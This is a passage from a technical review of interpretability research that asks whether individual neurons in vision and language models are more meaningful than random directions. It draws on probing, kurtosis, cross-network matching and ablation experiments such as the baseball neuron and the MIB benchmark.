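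| Experiment | Correct, neurons | Correct, learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If all the strongly activating images show fish and none of the contrasting images do, a participant can choose the fish without noticing that the neuron responds to scales. Colin and colleagues therefore tried to pick contrasting images from the same or related categories, though they think this only partly solved the problem.

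The advantage of learned directions grew with depth in both networks, whereas in Cunningham and colleagues' study it shrank. The networks, learning methods and judges all differed, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank in their study because features in late layers may be easiest to describe by their effect on the output, and the language model that wrote the explanations was not given that information.

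The human study did not test random directions. BERT's random directions also produced coherent top sentences, so participants would probably have scored above 50% on them too. We can't tell how large the gap between that score and the neurons' 76–79% would have been.

The study does contain a measure that allows a rough comparison. For a direction **v** in a layer of *p* neurons, Colin and colleagues computed

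alignment = (√*p* − ‖**v**‖₁ / ‖**v**‖₂) / (√*p* − 1),

where ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖**v**‖₂ is the length of **v**. A single neuron scores 1 and a perfectly even mixture scores 0. The learned directions averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. A direction with random Gaussian weights would score about 0.2 in a wide layer. The learned directions are therefore closer to the neuron axes than random ones are, but a long way from being single neurons. The method itself probably contributes, because directions without negative weights tend to be sparse and each came from images chosen for one neuron.

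Colin and colleagues interpret the lower alignment in ResNet50 as a sign of more superposition, though it is more directly a sign of distributed representations. The lower alignment may explain why participants found ResNet50's learned directions significantly easier to interpret than VGG16's, but found the two networks' neurons about equally difficult. A ranking of networks by how interpretable their neurons are can therefore partly reflect how well their features line up with neurons.

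For probes, the benefit of learned directions depends on how many the probe is allowed to use. Learned directions made the inputs of Shen's probes easier to name, but probes that used them rarely beat ordinary probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' like-for-like comparison. This makes sense because a dense probe can already form any direction. Learned directions mainly help people who want to examine a few directions separately.

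### Kurtosis

All the measures so far need labels, raters or explanations. Kurtosis needs only the activations. It measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are:

kurtosis = mean of (*a* − μ)⁴ / σ⁴,

where μ is the mean of the activation *a* and σ is its standard deviation. Every Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A neuron that has a fixed activation on 1% of tokens and is otherwise at zero has a kurtosis of 98.

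Mixing removes the heavy tails. In a weighted sum of independent neurons with the same distribution, the excess of kurtosis over 3 is multiplied by Σ*wⱼ*⁴ / (Σ*wⱼ*²)², which is about 3/*d* when the *d* weights are random Gaussian numbers. With 8,192 neurons like the one above, a random direction would have a kurtosis of 3 + 95 × 3/8,192, or about 3.03, close to the Gaussian value of 3. A large difference in kurtosis between neurons and random directions therefore shows that the neuron axes are unusual, and measuring it doesn't require naming any features.

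But in an MLP layer the difference can be trivial. Suppose a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is Gaussian with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1. The neuron need not detect anything meaningful, since even random input weights can give a Gaussian pre-activation. Yet it is active on only 2% of inputs, and its activation has a kurtosis of about 190. High kurtosis after the nonlinearity may therefore result only from the nonlinearity setting most values to zero.

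Kurtosis is more informative where no elementwise nonlinearity acts. The extreme values that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found in a few residual coordinates are heavy tails of this kind. Even there, heavy tails don't imply a clear meaning, given that Cunningham and colleagues found residual coordinates no easier to explain than random directions. (The two groups studied different models.)

Cunningham and colleagues also tested the connection directly by correlating the kurtosis of learned directions with their explanation scores. Their text gives a correlation of 0.24 and their table gives 0.15. With either figure, kurtosis accounts for less than 6% of the variation in the scores. It still has some use as a guide, since independent component analysis, which looks for non-Gaussian directions, did best among the methods they compared with the autoencoder.

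### Matching neurons across networks

Another way to avoid human labels is to compare neurons across two networks. Researchers train the networks from different random starting weights, run both on the same inputs, and record the highest correlation between a given neuron in the first network and any neuron in the second. For the random baseline, they repeat the measurement after randomly rotating the second network's activations.

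This is much like the single-neuron probe, with a neuron's activation in place of the label. If one neuron in the second network carries the same signal, the correlation is close to 1. If *m* independent neurons share the signal equally, the best one has a correlation of 1/√*m*. The best of 8,192 random directions reaches about 0.044 in either case. As with probes, neurons would lose their advantage over random directions when the signal is spread over about 512 neurons.

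Trained networks matched better than a rotated baseline in *Soft Matching Distance*, but in Brown and colleagues' study they mostly matched worse than untrained networks. Attributing a match to training therefore requires both controls.

A good match between neurons in two networks doesn't show what those neurons represent. Both networks could develop a neuron for an uninteresting regularity in the text, or the same polysemantic neuron if the features it combines rarely occur together. A poor match is also ambiguous, because networks can represent the same features with different combinations of neurons.

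*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) models two networks that each compress the same *n* features into *m* neurons, using independent random linear maps. It derives the similarity scores that standard measures, including representational similarity analysis and centred kernel alignment, would give the two networks. When *n* is much larger than *m*, the score is approximately *m*/*n*. Two layers with 8,192 neurons and the same 81,920 features would score only about 0.09, although a suitable decoder might recover every feature from both if few are active at once. In the paper's simulations, two networks with identical features sometimes scored lower than two that shared only some of their features but compressed them less.

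These measures compare the overall geometry of the activations, so rotating either network's neurons doesn't change the result. They therefore can't replace one-to-one matching as a test of whether neurons are special. The random maps are also a worst case, because the calculation excludes the related maps that networks would have if they tended to align features with neurons.

Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which learn directions in activation space, on pretrained image and language models. The autoencoder outputs were more similar across models than the raw activations. The models evidently share more than their raw activations show, so a low correlation between two networks' neurons is poor evidence that the networks learned different features.

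## Whether the network uses the neurons found

A probe uses a neuron's activation, but later layers receive only what the neuron adds to its layer's output. For neuron j, this is the activation aⱼ multiplied by the j-th column of W₂. If that column is close to zero, or points in a direction that has no effect on later layers, a classifier can identify French text perfectly from the neuron's activation even though the neuron doesn't change any of the network's predictions. Several other neurons may also carry the same information, in which case the network can do without this one. So even if single neurons classify much better than random directions, this does not show that the network uses them. Shi and colleagues argue that stronger claims require an intervention, in which a researcher changes something inside the network and measures the effect on its behaviour.

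Ranking units by how well they predict a label can give a different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's output. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) scores single coordinates of attention heads in both ways. It measures how much a coordinate's value reduces uncertainty about the input's label, which requires no change to the model, and how much the log probability of the correct answer falls when the coordinate is set to zero.

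### Zero and mean ablation

To test whether a neuron matters, researchers ablate it by replacing its activation aⱼ with a constant, then measure how much worse the model becomes. In zero ablation the constant is 0. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies this to MLP neurons and notes that it removes everything the neuron contributes through its output weights. In mean ablation the constant is the neuron's average activation μⱼ over a dataset, so the layer's output loses only (aⱼ − μⱼ) times the neuron's column of W₂. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) also describes optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimizes the ablated model's loss.

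The choice of constant matters most for neurons that are always active. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on French tokens and 5 on all others. Zero ablation removes a large contribution from every token, which may worsen the model's predictions on all text because the later layers were trained with that contribution present. Mean ablation removes only the small difference between French and other text.

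*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compares ways of replacing neuron activations in OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B by ablating increasing numbers of randomly chosen attention neurons. Setting each neuron to the peak of its activation distribution did the least damage, and setting it to its mean or to zero did slightly more. Substituting randomly resampled activations did by far the most. The amount of damage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the activation.

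### French text and facts about people

Gurnee and colleagues zero-ablated their neurons for French, Go code and US patents one at a time and compared the model's loss with that of the intact model. Loss rose significantly on text in the neuron's category and hardly changed on other text. Ablating a single neuron raised loss on French text by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

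The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons (524,288 versus 12,288), and the effect is 40 times smaller. A neuron's share of the total may shrink as the number of neurons grows, although two models are too few to establish this. The larger model could also have more neurons that respond to French.

The lack of damage on other text is weaker evidence than it seems. A neuron that responds only to French has an activation near 0 on English, so setting it to 0 there changes almost nothing. The damage on French is more informative, but we would need to compare it with the damage from ablating other neurons that are equally active on French.

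Gurnee and colleagues had the models classify people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive, using prompts with a few worked examples. Ablating individual neurons that predicted these facts had very little effect. The researchers suggest that an earlier part of the network may already have computed the fact, so that the neuron only responds to it, or that several neurons may supply the same fact, so that losing one does little harm.

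One could try to separate the explanations by ablating all the neurons that predict the fact. This should still have little effect if the neurons merely respond to the fact, but if they are copies of one another, the network should get worse once enough of them are removed.

### The baseball neuron

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a neuron with a clearer effect while studying how a language model connects the names of about 1,500 athletes with their sports. Neuron 6,045 in layer 5, written L5N6045, separates baseball players from other athletes with an AUC of 0.893. Ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players:

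| Model | Loss on baseball players | Equivalent probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.167 | 85% |
| Mean ablation of L5N6045 | 0.284 | 75% |
| Zero ablation of L5N6045 | 0.559 | 57% |

(The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct answer.)

Zero ablation raised the loss more than three times as much as mean ablation, perhaps partly because the mean still contains some baseball signal. If a third of the athletes in the average play baseball and the neuron is inactive on the others, mean ablation leaves a third of the neuron's usual activation on baseball players. The loss may also rise more than proportionally to the activation removed, and an activation of 0 may be unusual for this neuron. Mean ablation therefore gives the more cautious estimate, and the rise is still substantial for one neuron.

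The team also traced the neuron's effect on the output to an attention head in layer 16, which picks up the neuron's contribution, raising the model's score for baseball and lowering its score for football. The neuron partly amplifies a signal that earlier layers have already produced, because its input weights resemble its output weights (cosine 0.456). But when the team removed that signal's direction and two related ones from the neuron's input, its AUC fell only from about 0.89 to 0.83. The amplification is also relevant to the first explanation for the factual neurons, because a neuron that responds to an earlier result can still affect the output.

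L5N6045 also responds to text that has nothing to do with baseball. In news articles, it was active in baseball contexts and in some about cricket. On Wikipedia, it responded to the word "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". The team did not investigate these responses in detail, and the reported losses cover only baseball players. The neuron measurably affects answers about baseball, but we don't know whether that is its main effect on ordinary text.

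### How redundancy hides an effect

A neuron can be important even if ablating it alone has a small effect. Suppose there are two possible answers, and three neurons each add 2 to the score of the correct one. With all three active, the correct answer leads by 6 and has a probability of 0.998. Without one of them, it leads by 4 and has a probability of 0.982. Accuracy doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.002 to 0.018. The two answers become equally likely only when all three neurons are removed, which raises the loss to 0.69.

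Google DeepMind's team recommends measuring loss rather than accuracy because, when several components contribute to an answer, removing one rarely changes which answer ranks first. If Gurnee and colleagues measured accuracy on the factual questions, they could have missed an effect too small to change the top answer.

Loss can also fail to reveal redundancy. If later layers respond the same way whether one or all three of the neurons are active, removing any two of them changes nothing. Later components may also compensate for an ablation (self-repair), and the Google DeepMind team warns that this can make single-neuron results hard to interpret. Ablating neurons in groups helps reveal exact copies but is less useful for self-repair, because the compensating component may be in a different layer and inactive until the ablation.

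The effect of ablating a neuron may also depend on which prediction the researcher measures. The Google DeepMind team chose nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan and mean-ablated the neurons in five MLP layers one at a time. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year he entered the NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics. A researcher who tests only predictions of an athlete's sport could therefore miss a neuron that matters for predicting the athlete's team.

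### Matching a neuron with a random direction

The French, factual and baseball experiments compare an ablated model with an intact one. They can't show whether neurons matter more than other directions, because any large enough change to a layer will do some damage. The missing experiment is to choose the best neuron and the best random direction for a feature in the same way, ablate each, and compare the damage.

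Mean ablation extends easily to directions. For a direction v of length 1, one replaces the activations a with

a − (v·a − μ)v,

where μ is the average of v·a. This fixes the direction's value at its average and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. If v is a single neuron, the formula is ordinary mean ablation.

The two ablations should make changes with the same variance, since otherwise the one that removes more has an unfair advantage. If the best neuron has a variance of 9 and the random direction has a variance of 1, the experimenter can move the neuron only a third of the way to its mean. Both changes then have a variance of 1. (The full ablation is still worth reporting.)

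However, matching overall variance isn't enough for a fair comparison. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the 1% of tokens with the feature and 0 elsewhere. Its variance is 0.99, but mean-ablating it changes the activation by 9.9 on tokens with the feature and by only 0.1 on the rest. Mean-ablating a random direction with the same variance typically changes the activation along it by about 1 on every token. The damage from ablating the neuron would therefore be concentrated on tokens with the feature even if the network were equally sensitive to all directions.

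A second control removes this advantage. On each token, the experimenter subtracts aⱼ − μⱼ, the amount by which ablation changes the neuron, along a random direction instead. The two changes then have the same size on every token and differ only in direction. W₂ may also amplify one direction more than another, so it would help to repeat the comparison with changes of equal size in the layer's output.

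Every test should report the rise in loss separately for inputs with the feature and inputs without it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) makes a particularly clean comparison of this kind in a transformer that solves number puzzles. It uses 1,000 boards on which two cells each have only one possible digit, and mean-ablates the neurons associated with the cell that the model is about to fill. The correct digit's score for that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose by 0.66. Because both cells are on the same board, a difference between inputs can't explain the result.

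What should we expect from the matched experiment? The simplified layer of 8,192 neurons gives a rough idea. Suppose an ideal dense probe has a separation of 4 before any ablation. After a full ablation, a newly trained ideal probe would have the following separation:

| How the layer represents the feature | After ablating the best neuron | After ablating the best random direction |
|---|---|---|
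| One dedicated neuron | 0 | 4.0 |
| Four neurons equally | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| A random mixture of all neurons | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The best random direction contains only about 0.2% of the squared separation, so removing it leaves the feature almost intact. Removing the neuron should therefore do more damage if the neuron carries a substantial share of a feature that the network uses. If it does no more damage, the network may use other neurons for the feature, or it may not use this layer's version of the feature at all.

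A third ablation, which removes the direction that best separates the two classes, can help decide between them. In the simplified layer, this direction is the difference between the class means. If removing it does damage but removing the neuron does not, that would suggest the network uses a distributed feature. If neither does damage, the network may not need the feature from this layer, although redundancy elsewhere could hide an effect.

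It is unclear whether anyone has run this experiment. Gurnee and colleagues tested random directions only as classifiers, and the closest published designs each lack part of the experiment. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), which studies how audio-language models judge cognitive impairment, zeroes selected sets of neurons and compares each with 20 random sets that have the same number of neurons in every layer. For the eight sets with the largest effects, it adds 20 random sets that are also matched for how often and how strongly their neurons are active. The added sets control well for activity, but all the random sets consist of neurons rather than mixtures of neurons.

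*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablates directions by removing them from the residual stream at every layer. Its negative control is a direction that failed an earlier validation test, not a random direction matched for variance. *Prune to Probe* (2026) excludes any case in which matched random interventions also change the outcome substantially, even when the chosen intervention has a much larger effect. Such a case may be sensitive to disturbance in general.

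### Coordinates and learned directions in a benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of studying the internals of language models, compared several kinds of unit by their effect on the output. It measured this effect by transplanting a unit's value from one input to another rather than removing the unit. For example, one hypothesis was that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. The model runs on 17 + 25, where a one is carried, and on 30 + 47, where none is. If certain units represent the carry, transplanting their values from the second sum to the first should change the first answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the predicted answer.

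The table shows scores for Llama-3.1 8B on addition and on ARC (Easy), a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each entry is the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Units | ARC: answer letter | ARC: position of the answer | Addition: the carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the task | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Single coordinates | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
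| Principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| Sparse autoencoder outputs | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |

Single coordinates did better than sparse autoencoder outputs on all three variables and came fairly close to the trained directions. In Gemma-2 2B the pattern was similar on ARC, but all four methods averaged between 31 and 33 on the carry. Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than neurons. But they call any coordinate of a hidden vector a "neuron", and these tests are mostly on the residual stream, so the tests don't measure the advantage of MLP neurons.

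None of the five baselines in this part of the benchmark uses a random basis. The trained directions start out random, but training fits them to the task. (A separate part, on finding circuits, includes circuits with randomly chosen connections, which did far worse than the best methods.) Without a random basis, we can't tell whether single coordinates did well because their axes are special. The method for selecting coordinates can choose many at once, and a large enough set might do well in almost any basis. The benchmark already allows researchers to rotate a hidden vector before selecting coordinates from it, so adding this baseline would only require a random rotation.

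*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, methods that transform the hidden vector nonlinearly brought substantial improvements, so the most effective units may not be directions.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues did study MLP neurons. In their agreement test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the right verb form after beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where "have" is correct and "has" is wrong. For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate each unit's effect on the choice and 40 other pairs for testing. They kept the units with the largest estimated effects as the circuit and measured two things:

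- Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains when everything outside the circuit is mean-ablated. It should be close to 1.
- Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit is mean-ablated. It should be close to 0.

With their best method for estimating effects, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures, which is about as few units as with sparse autoencoders. The completeness result indicates that no adequate backup for this task remained outside the circuit. It applies to the circuit as a whole, so single neurons within it could still replace one another.

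Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with the coordinates of the MLP's output, W₂a. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of neurons, with no elementwise nonlinearity of its own. Circuits built from these coordinates needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from neurons, and the difference was similar in Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Among the recent causal results, this is the closest to a comparison between neurons and mixtures of neurons. But the factor of 100 isn't an estimate of how much worse random directions would do, because W₂ is trained rather than random and the output has fewer coordinates than there are neurons.

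In their study of state capitals, they multiplied the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of the questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas. Before tracing these circuits, they had excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. These neurons were always active, so they seemed to carry no task-specific information despite their large estimated effects. A neuron can therefore affect the output without predicting the feature under study, and the reverse is also possible.

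The comparison of bases doesn't include random directions either, but an approximate test of them would take little extra computation. Let g be the gradient of the model's preference with respect to a layer's activations, and let Δ be the difference in activations between the two sentences of a pair. For small changes, the effect of a direction v of length 1 is about (g·v)(Δ·v). Over any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to the same total, g·Δ. One could therefore rotate the recorded gradients and activations at random, select the directions with the largest estimated effects, and check by ablation how many a faithful and complete circuit needs. If circuits in random bases needed far more than 200 directions, that would be direct evidence that the neuron axes matter for the model's behaviour on this task as well as for a probe.
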